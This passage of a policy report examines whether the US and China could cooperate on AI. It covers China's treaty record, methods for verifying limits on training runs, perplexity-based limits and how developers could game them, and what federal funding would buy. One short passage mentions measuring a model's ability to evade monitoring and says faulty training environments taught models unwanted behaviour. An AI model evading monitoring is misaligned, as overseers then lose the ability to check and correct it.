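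China's record in other agreements is mixed, but better where outsiders can check its compliance. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has accepted hundreds of inspections. China also promised to stop producing the gas CFC-11 under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, but in the 2010s monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected new emissions from eastern China. Beijing cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The case is relevant to AI because the offenders were apparently private firms, and because foreign measurements gave the government a reason to act.

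Promises that are hard to check have been kept less reliably. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Such attacks seemed to fall for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

Beijing has also used communication channels as leverage. In February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing could likewise cut off an AI incident channel when the two governments most need it. Chinese officials can answer that Washington has withdrawn from agreements too, including the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

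### What would change people's minds

The best evidence would come from trying a small project and watching it closely. If the two countries ran the chip-monitor test at Qinghe for a year, American counterintelligence staff could list beforehand everything they expected the Chinese engineers to learn, then compare the list with what the engineers actually saw, asked about and copied. No AI project between the two governments has produced such a record. If the engineers learned nothing beyond the list, opponents would have much less reason to fear work on verification, though they would still have good reason to object to joint tests of hacking.

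Opponents would also have less reason to worry if the American lead proves to depend mainly on chips. Researchers could check whether Chinese models improved faster after American companies published important safety methods. If they didn't, the methods were probably worth little to a rival. This would be hard to measure because many things affect a model's progress at once, but even a rough result would be better than the present guesswork.

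Supporters of a joint effort should change their minds if a Chinese developer used a technique from a joint test to build a better hacking tool, or if Chinese partners demanded access to American data centers while refusing visits to their own. They should also worry if Beijing ignored the first serious call on the incident channel. If Beijing replied with records that helped an American company trace an attack, that would be some of the best evidence in the supporters' favor.

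The answer would do little to change some people's views. A person who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone may accept a shorter American lead in exchange for a working inspection tool, while someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be the greater catastrophe may be unwilling to give up even two weeks of the American lead.

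## Could compliance with an agreement on AI development be checked?

Giving up part of a lead for an inspection tool makes sense only if the tool works, and engineers have so far tested only small parts of one. Under an agreement to limit AI development, inspectors would have to confirm that nobody is secretly conducting a training run above the agreed size, and that declared data centers are being used as their owners say. To find a secret site, they would look for chips, buildings and people. At a declared site, they would know where the chips are but would have to learn what the chips are computing, preferably without seeing the owner's models.

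### An illustrative training run

Suppose two countries ban training runs above 10^27 operations, and a developer in one of them secretly attempts a run just over the limit. If each chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in practice, the run takes about 29 million chip-days, for example about 290,000 chips for 100 days.

At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $8.7 billion. They would draw around 290 megawatts continuously, enough to power well over 200,000 American homes. The developer could use a tenth as many chips, but the run would take almost three years, and better algorithms might make it pointless before it finished.

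*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for checking or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to a fairly generous 10^27 floating-point operations.

### Finding chips and hidden sites

The most promising way to prevent a secret training run is to track the chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, follow it to a data center, and later visit a random sample of sites to see whether the chips are still there. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new chips, because governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection.

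Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, more than three times as many as the secret run needs. The missing chips probably belong to many small owners, but the available records can't prove it. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located only about 15% of the chips in its survey of large data centers.

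Servers in known places could help verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. A very fast reply would show that the chip was nearby. The chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, though, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted the key could fake the location.

Satellites are good at finding large data centers, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

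The illustrative run would therefore be easy to see if the developer put it in one building. But the developer could divide the chips among 58 sites of 5,000 each, with each site using less than 10 megawatts. Training across many sites is currently less efficient. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that this efficiency loss will become very small, so that their proposals would still work if it did.

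Electricity records can narrow the search for hidden data centers, because a data center draws nearly constant power while most offices and shops use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need to get the records from local utilities, and a government hiding a site would be unlikely to hand them over.

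Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips if the owners did not try to hide them. If the owners did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### Inspecting a declared data center

Inspectors could start visiting declared sites almost immediately. They would count the chips, install cameras, and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They could also have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. But they can't tell by looking at a running server whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. They could ask to read the code, but many owners would refuse because it contains trade secrets.

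*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six separate layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people. Baker and colleagues designed each layer to work alone if inspectors fully implement it, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

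#### Security features inside the chips

Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could keep a signed log of the chip's work, which inspectors could use to confirm that a model came from the declared code and data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted except inside a program that both sides have approved. An inspector could test a model this way and see only the result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the method with Anthropic.

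These features would give inspectors the most exact information, but they are also the easiest to attack, because the owner keeps the chips in its own building for years. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in security features of this type, including both its own and those of its rival AMD. Engineers often can't repair such a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Each country would also have to trust chips designed by the other's companies.

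Scher and Thiergart prefer putting a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Owners may object to a device that could destroy a $30,000 chip by mistake.

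#### Taps on the network

During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model. A network tap would copy a random sample of this traffic so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Taps on the cables between server racks would fit existing data centers but would miss the traffic inside each rack. To capture all the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign parts right beside the AI chips. Inspectors would also need the traffic unencrypted or the decryption keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a gateway that would record the traffic in a way both sides could trust.

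A simpler idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with other groups. The slow connections would be enough to send text to customers but not for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. The limit may become less effective as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer rewards good results. Much of that work is generating answers, which doesn't need fast connections between groups.

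#### Power sensors

Power sensors have produced the most encouraging test results so far. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power use while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. When the researchers disguised training using four methods, an improved version of the software caught at least 99% of it for three of the methods.

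Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, rather than teaching software to recognize training. Inspectors using this method don't have to guess how someone might cheat. In a day of testing on one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

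The method fails if the owner tampers with the reference recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the reference data, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the chip while making the recording.

Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Kimpson also did not test whether an owner could evade the detector by studying it and adapting. At the false alarm rate in the test, a data center with 290,000 chips would produce about 33,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. That approach should detect a large training run, but no one has tested it yet.

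#### Re-running part of the work

A developer could save snapshots of a model during training and give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each one, which would make it very hard to change the records later. The inspectors would pick a few stretches of the training at random, rerun each one from one snapshot to the next, and see whether they got nearly the same result.

They would do this on a cluster of computers that both sides trust. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines, while the developer's side would guard the room and check that nobody left with a copy of the model. Nobody has built such a cluster for this purpose.

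Inspectors would need 12 days to repeat one hour of the illustrative run on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips, so checking ten random hours would take about four months. Those ten hours would give them an 89% chance of picking at least one false hour if the developer had faked a fifth of the run, but only an 18% chance if it had faked 2%. Researchers have also found ways to fake training records that pass a simple check of this kind, so inspectors would need further tests.

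Re-running declared work shows whether it is genuine, but inspectors also have to show that the chips did nothing else. They would add up the declared work and compare it with the total computing estimated from power sensors. In a country with 5 million declared chips, the secret run would use less than 6% of them, so a 6% measurement error could hide it entirely.

#### Cryptographic proofs

In theory, a developer could prove mathematically that a training run followed the rules without revealing the model or the data. Inspectors could check the proof quickly on an ordinary computer, and they would not have to trust the developer's chips. But systems for proving a neural network's computations have typically needed thousands of times as much computing as the computations themselves. Even at a thousand times, proving the whole illustrative run would take 290 million chips for 100 days, about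 14 times as many chips as Epoch AI counted in the world.

Cryptographic methods that need less computation, such as signatures and fingerprints of snapshots, are already practical. They can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project would also need builders, electricians and chip suppliers, and any of these people might reveal it. Governments could offer rewards and anonymous ways to report violations, and inspectors could meet employees regularly in person so that an employer could not easily keep them quiet.

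Methods that rely on insiders, such as whistleblowing, are cheap and need little new technology. They also make the technical checks harder to defeat, because anyone who tampers with the sensors or falsifies the records could report it. But a government could reduce the risk of leaks by using a small, carefully chosen team and watching it closely. The threat of prison would deter many potential whistleblowers, especially in China. AI could also reduce the number of people who know about a project, since it already does a growing share of the research and coding.

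National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. They have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency about secret nuclear work. However, they may be unwilling to publish their evidence, and a rival can dismiss an accusation it can't check.

### If better algorithms cut the need tenfold

If researchers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the limit would have to fall to 10^26 operations to prevent a secret training run. The run would need only 29,000 chips for 100 days, cost about $870 million, and draw 29 megawatts. It could be split across six sites, each drawing less than 5 megawatts.

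Hiding the run would become much more realistic. The run would take about 3% of the million or so untraced chips. In the country with 5 million declared chips, it would use about 0.6% of them, so measurements would have to be ten times as precise. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could rule out a carefully hidden site of that size.

After another tenfold improvement, 2,900 chips would be enough, and satellites would help little. At the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty from MIRI's leaders, a secret run would need about 290 chips, which would fit in three shipping containers. Inspectors could enforce such a limit only if they had tracked nearly every chip from the beginning.

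Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit falls, the search for hidden sites will fail first. Chip tracking should remain more reliable, because inspectors follow each chip individually and a lower limit doesn't make a chip harder to follow. An agreement could also restrict research on better algorithms, but a new algorithm may be a few pages of code, which is far easier to hide than a data center.

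### Choosing what to limit

Computing power is attractive to limit because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But it is a rough measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that the same amount of computing gives different gains depending on the kind of training. Training a model to reason, which comes after it has learned from a large body of text, can improve its abilities with less computing than extending that earlier stage.

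On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested instead using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures and proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

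A perplexity limit would address part of the algorithm problem. If a developer found a way for a model to learn more efficiently from text, the model's perplexity would fall even with the same amount of computing, so the limit would still apply.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but objected that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was less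 capable.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models unwanted behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's history supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously. The scores have fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, so a limit might have more effect now.

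In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (likely range 35% to 75%). A limit might therefore halve the pace of progress at most. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Their developers would also put more effort into the second stage of training if a limit blocked the first.

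Companies could also manipulate the perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one without reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as a first standard that companies could improve later. They add that unused discoveries would pile up while the limit was in force, so a company that broke it could advance very quickly.

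Perplexity has a more basic weakness for an agreement between rivals, because nobody can measure it from outside. Inspectors need the model and a set of text that the developer hasn't used for training. A developer with a secret model would not submit it. Inspectors would still have to track chips and watch data centers, and could use perplexity only as an additional test of declared models. Pachocki's proposal was for AI companies, which have some reason to cooperate with an auditor, and it did not name an auditor.

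Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking the share of the company's research that AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. These quantities are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but checking them in another country would require much deeper access than a power sensor does.

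### What remains unbuilt

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification of rules on AI in weapons. Scher and Thiergart also thought most of their methods needed years of research. The table combines these estimates with the 2026 results.

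| Method | Readiness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Could start now | Permission to enter; a full list of existing chips |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Need little preparation | Protection for people who speak |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Under two years to design and test one version | Proof that it withstands expert attack; mass production |
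| Power sensors | Tested on one chip | Tests on whole clusters and against owners who adapt |
| Network taps | Early designs | Equipment that can read traffic between individual chips |
| Re-running samples | Needs more research | A trusted cluster; better tests for faked records |
| Security features inside chips | On sale, but probably hackable | Secure designs in the leading chips |
| Proof of a whole training run | Far too expensive | A very large cut in computing cost |

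The time estimates are informed guesses, and they are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who each helped write one of the other two reports, also co-wrote the Oxford one. Many of the people working on verification also want an agreement to be possible. However, Harack and colleagues based their conclusions on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms. Five years seems reasonable for large declared data centers, but too hopeful for hidden sites if the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

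Public money could pay for the cheating competition that Fist and colleagues proposed, which could test power sensors and network taps on many chips at once. It could also pay for a trusted cluster to re-run samples and for open designs of secure processors.

The register of chips is more urgent, because a complete one would take years to build and no later invention could fully replace it. A sensor finished in 2030 could still go into a data center built in 2027, provided inspectors know where the data center is. Each year without a register adds millions of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

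## What it would cost, and whether federal money would add anything

A chip register, a trusted cluster and a cheating competition would probably cost little by federal standards. Published estimates for related work range from a few million dollars a year to several billion, mainly because they cover very different jobs. It is harder to say whether federal money would buy anything that companies, charities and other governments aren't already paying for.

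### Published estimates

The most detailed estimate is for CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the center and estimated how many people each would need. It assumed each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, which is a top-of-scale federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. It added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. It estimated that a limited center would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the estimate for a limited center.

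Only a small part of the $84 million is for work abroad. IFP sets aside $10.2 million for sharing findings, shaping international standards and dealing with industry, so joint work with foreign institutes would get less than that. Just under $6 million is for computing, which would pay for testing models but not for a cluster to test inspection devices.

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates the cost of an international body from the budgets of 20 existing organizations, grouped by function. Those budgets run from $10 million a year for the United Nations climate science panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station. The top of each resulting range is ten times the bottom.

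| Proposal | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limited CAISSI (IFP) | $26 million | Staff needed for each task |
| Equipped CAISSI (IFP) | $84 million | Staff needed for each task |
| Fellowships and fast grants for AI security research (Kraprayoon) | $40 million, perhaps after a fellowship pilot of $5 million to $10 million | Rough total, including the grants |
| Shared research institute with allies (the 2021 commission) | $12 million | Initial estimate |
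| International body that summarizes the science (Curl) | $5 million to $50 million | Budgets of similar bodies |
| International body that enforces standards (Curl) | $50 million to $500 million | Budgets of similar bodies |
| International joint research program (Curl) | $1 billion to $10 billion | Budgets of similar bodies |

Nobody seems to have published an itemized budget for a federal verification research program. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes housing one in an Energy Department laboratory, with a defense contract for the chipmaker Nvidia and possibly a link to a British program. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checks on chip exports that could start within about a year, but it judges the costs qualitatively, without modeling them. A member of Congress who wanted to fund verification research in a spending bill would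 therefore have to guess at the amount.

### What Washington and the companies spend now

Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission for AI in science, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to models (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would limit the department's Genesis work to about $468 million.

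Federal spending on AI safety is much smaller, though the government doesn't appear to publish a total. The clearest figure is CAISSI's $10 million a year. IFP counts $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes half of a temporary loan from a federal technology fund. The Genesis commitments are more than 300 times that. The four largest American AI companies plan to spend so much on infrastructure in 2026 that little more than an hour of it would cover the cost of an equipped CAISSI.

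These comparisons show that the country could easily afford the work, but not how much it needs to spend. A good test can be cheap even if the model cost billions to train. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its institute to match Britain's spending as a share of the national budget. But both institutes test many of the same models, and a bigger government doesn't need ten times as many people to test them.

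### What older programs cost and delivered

Past programs are a better guide to what such sums can achieve. The amounts for Nunn-Lugar, the Energy Department and ITER are rounded.

| Program | Yearly cost | American share | What it delivered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test-ban monitoring | $139 million in 2025 | About a fifth, plus the cost of its own stations | A global sensor network that detected all six North Korean tests | The treaty has never taken effect |
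| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections | $161 million from the regular budget in 2022 | About a quarter, plus voluntary payments | Findings on nuclear material in 188 countries in 2022 | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret program before 1991 |
| Nunn-Lugar program to secure Soviet weapons | About $400 million | Nearly all in the early years | Help in deactivating more than 7,600 warheads | Some costly plants went unused, and Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 |
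| Energy Department nonproliferation research | Over $700 million in fiscal 2023 | All | Satellite sensors and seismic methods for detecting nuclear explosions | Poor records of which projects led to usable tools |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | About $240 million from the United States in recent years | 9% of construction | Giant magnets and other parts, but no working reactor yet | Start-up slipped from about 2016 to 2034 |

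The test-ban network is probably the closest parallel to a system for monitoring AI. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs it from Vienna with 325 staff. By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations had met its technical standards, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A Chinese station that detects very low-pitched sound in the air met them that year.

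China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, so governments have paid for a working inspection system for almost 30 years without the treaty taking effect. That is encouraging for people who want to build AI inspection tools before there is an agreement, though good instruments alone haven't been enough to bring the treaty into force.

In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, DiNanno argued against the American payments, which he put at $29 million a year. He objected that the United States pays for its own stations and also subsidizes other countries'. He pointed out that a Russian station shut down after a failed missile test in 2019, and that China had often blocked data from its stations. A country could switch off an AI sensor in the same way. Other governments would know the data had stopped, but they would still have to decide how to respond.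 DiNanno later became under secretary of state for arms control, so his view matters to anyone who wants the State Department to fund something similar.

The IAEA's work in Iran gives a rough price for monitoring one country. Inspections there cost about $1 million a month after a preliminary nuclear deal in November 2013, according to Defense One's *The Tiny, Cash-Strapped Agency at the Heart of the Iran Deal* (2015). Iran had only a few main nuclear sites, so monitoring a country with hundreds of large data centers would cost more. NPEC's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* puts the cost of checking nuclear disarmament at anywhere from tens of millions to billions a year.

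The Nunn-Lugar program paid to dismantle Soviet missiles and submarines and to protect what remained. It was one of the best bargains in American defense spending, but it also wasted money. The Pentagon spent about $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for space launches. An AI program could waste money in the same way if it manufactured thousands of chip meters before China had agreed to install any.

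ITER includes the United States, China and Russia, along with the European Union, Japan, India and South Korea. Members mostly contribute parts they make at home, so most of the American money goes to American laboratories and companies, which makes the spending easier to defend in Congress. But parts made in different countries are harder to assemble, and engineers had to repair sections of the reactor vessel whose edges didn't match the design. AI inspection devices are much smaller, and a program to build them wouldn't need a shared construction site.

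### What $1 million, $50 million and $500 million would buy

Suppose Congress funded verification research for one year at each of these levels. The example uses IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, along with assumed prices of $3 an hour to rent an advanced chip and $3.5 million for a full rack of 72 chips. The split between the items is illustrative.

| | $1 million | $50 million | $500 million |
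|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 2 people, $0.7 million | 60 people, $21 million | 400 people, $140 million |
| AI chips | 8 rented for almost six months, $0.1 million | 288 bought, $14 million | 2,880 bought, $140 million |
| Sensors and device design | $0.1 million | $5 million | $100 million |
| Secure rooms, power and cooling | None | $3 million | $50 million |
| Outside research and expert attackers | None | $5 million | $50 million |
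| Travel, translation and legal work | $0.1 million | $2 million | $20 million |

With $1 million, two engineers could repeat the power-sensor experiments on a server with eight chips instead of one. They could also visit a British laboratory and compare results. The experiment would be useful, but they would learn little from it about large data centers.

The $50 million program could test sensors and network taps on hundreds of chips at once and pay experts to try to defeat these devices. It could also host the cheating competition. After the first year, the $14 million for chips could go toward building better devices. But the program's cluster would have only a thousandth as many chips as the illustrative secret training run, so engineers would still have to show that their results held at full scale.

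With $500 million, the government could design its own secure monitoring chips, make the first batches and train inspectors. That is more than three times the entire budget of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. The program would also need 400 specialists, and the field now has barely 50 by optimistic counts. Much of the first year's money would therefore go to recruiting and retraining, or to contractors who relabel existing work as "verification". This is another reason to start near $50 million and build up in stages.

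### Would it add to private and foreign money?

Federal money adds something only if it pays for work that otherwise wouldn't happen. Suppose a foundation is about to give $3 million to a university team building a power sensor, and NSF offers the team the same amount. If the foundation then pays another team to attack the sensor, the field gains $3 million of work. If it spends the money on malaria nets instead, the federal grant adds nothing to AI research.

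Verification hardware has little private funding for federal money to displace. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million in total. If a $50 million federal program displaced all of it, the field would still gain at least $40 million. Displacement is a bigger worry for general AI safety research, where charities, companies and the British government already spend much more.

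Some private funders have joined public programs. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, is part of Britain's Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to $1.3 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a fund of up to $10 million for studying interactions among AI agents, which also includes a British public research agency. These cases show that public money doesn't necessarily deter donors, but not that it attracts new money, because the donors might have supported similar work anyway.

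A new program could also displace other federal research. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. If agencies moved existing AI funds into security, as Kraprayoon suggests, some other AI project would lose its grant. Competition is already intense, and Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the Genesis Mission chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, about one in 18.

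Federal money would add the most if it paid for work that private funders can't do, such as testing devices against classified methods of attack, and the least if it duplicated the open university grants that charities already make.

### When money isn't the limit

Curl warns that people too easily assume that more money would make an international body succeed, when the real obstacle is a lack of political will or fear of leaking secrets. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993) came after Iraq's secret nuclear program and North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors. A bigger budget wouldn't have opened North Korea's sites. In Iraq, inspectors had mostly visited sites the government had declared, and they later needed new legal powers to look elsewhere.

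For AI, money is probably the main limit on early domestic research. CAISSI can't buy a test cluster with its present budget, and the experiments on single chips could expand quickly with money for more chips. Above about $50 million, the shortage of people would matter more. The government can pay some senior researchers above the ordinary salary cap, but AI companies can pay far more, and a top-level security clearance often takes many months.

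Entering a Chinese data center requires China's permission, however much the United States spends. Early spending can still be useful because engineers can test most devices in American or British buildings first. But Congress should be wary of paying for large-scale manufacturing or a permanent inspectorate before China has agreed to let anyone in.

### The risks of public money

Congress usually decides budgets one year at a time, which makes it hard to plan a five-year engineering project or make commitments to a foreign partner. In fiscal 2008 it gave ITER about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested, and American work on the project nearly stopped. Even the Genesis Mission, which has the President's support, has no final budget for fiscal 2027.

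A change of administration can do more damage than a late budget. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the United States among countries that had paid only part of their 2025 dues by the end of the year. China and Russia had paid in full. The organization collected 84% of the dues it charges in dollars, down from 95% in 2024, and the American shortfall probably explains much of the drop. In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reports of limits on American money for two nonproliferation agencies that the State Department considered important to national security.

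Unpaid dues also reduce US influence. The Washington Times (2007) reported that during an earlier dispute, Americans couldn't work at the CTBTO until Washington paid what it owed. If an AI body had the same rule and Washington fell behind on its dues, Chinese engineers could help design the body's tests without any Americans involved.

Some small technical bodies do survive. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) found that American payments to a commission that fights parasites of Great Lakes fish continued at about the usual level in fiscal 2025, while many other little-known bodies did badly. That commission benefits fishing communities in several states. An AI program might be safer from cuts if, besides devices for a possible treaty, it produced something that American banks or hospitals used every week, such as warnings about attacks.

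The last risk is pressure on findings, already a concern because CAISSI reports informally to the White House. Foreign donors can apply pressure too. Curl notes that voluntary payments make up over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, and that some observers thought it delayed declaring the coronavirus an emergency for fear of losing Chinese money. He wants an AI body to be able to do its core work even if all voluntary payments stopped, and favors limiting how much of a program any one donor can fund.

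The IAEA has a strict rule against using voluntary money for inspectors' salaries, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*. This makes it harder for a rich country to buy inspections of its enemies, but it also means the regular budget limits the number of inspectors. Washington helped keep that budget flat. In 1998 GAO asked the State Department to reconsider the flat-budget policy, partly because it left inspections dependent on extra American money, but the executive branch kept it. By 2023 the agency had about €150 million of unfunded planned work, according to VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023).

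Congress could fund joint tests on the condition that CAISI and its foreign partner release their results within 90 days, except for details that would help an attacker. An official who wanted to withhold anything else would have to send a signed explanation to the House and Senate appropriations committees. The White House could still pressure the scientists before they finished the report, but the foreign partner would have its own copy of the data.
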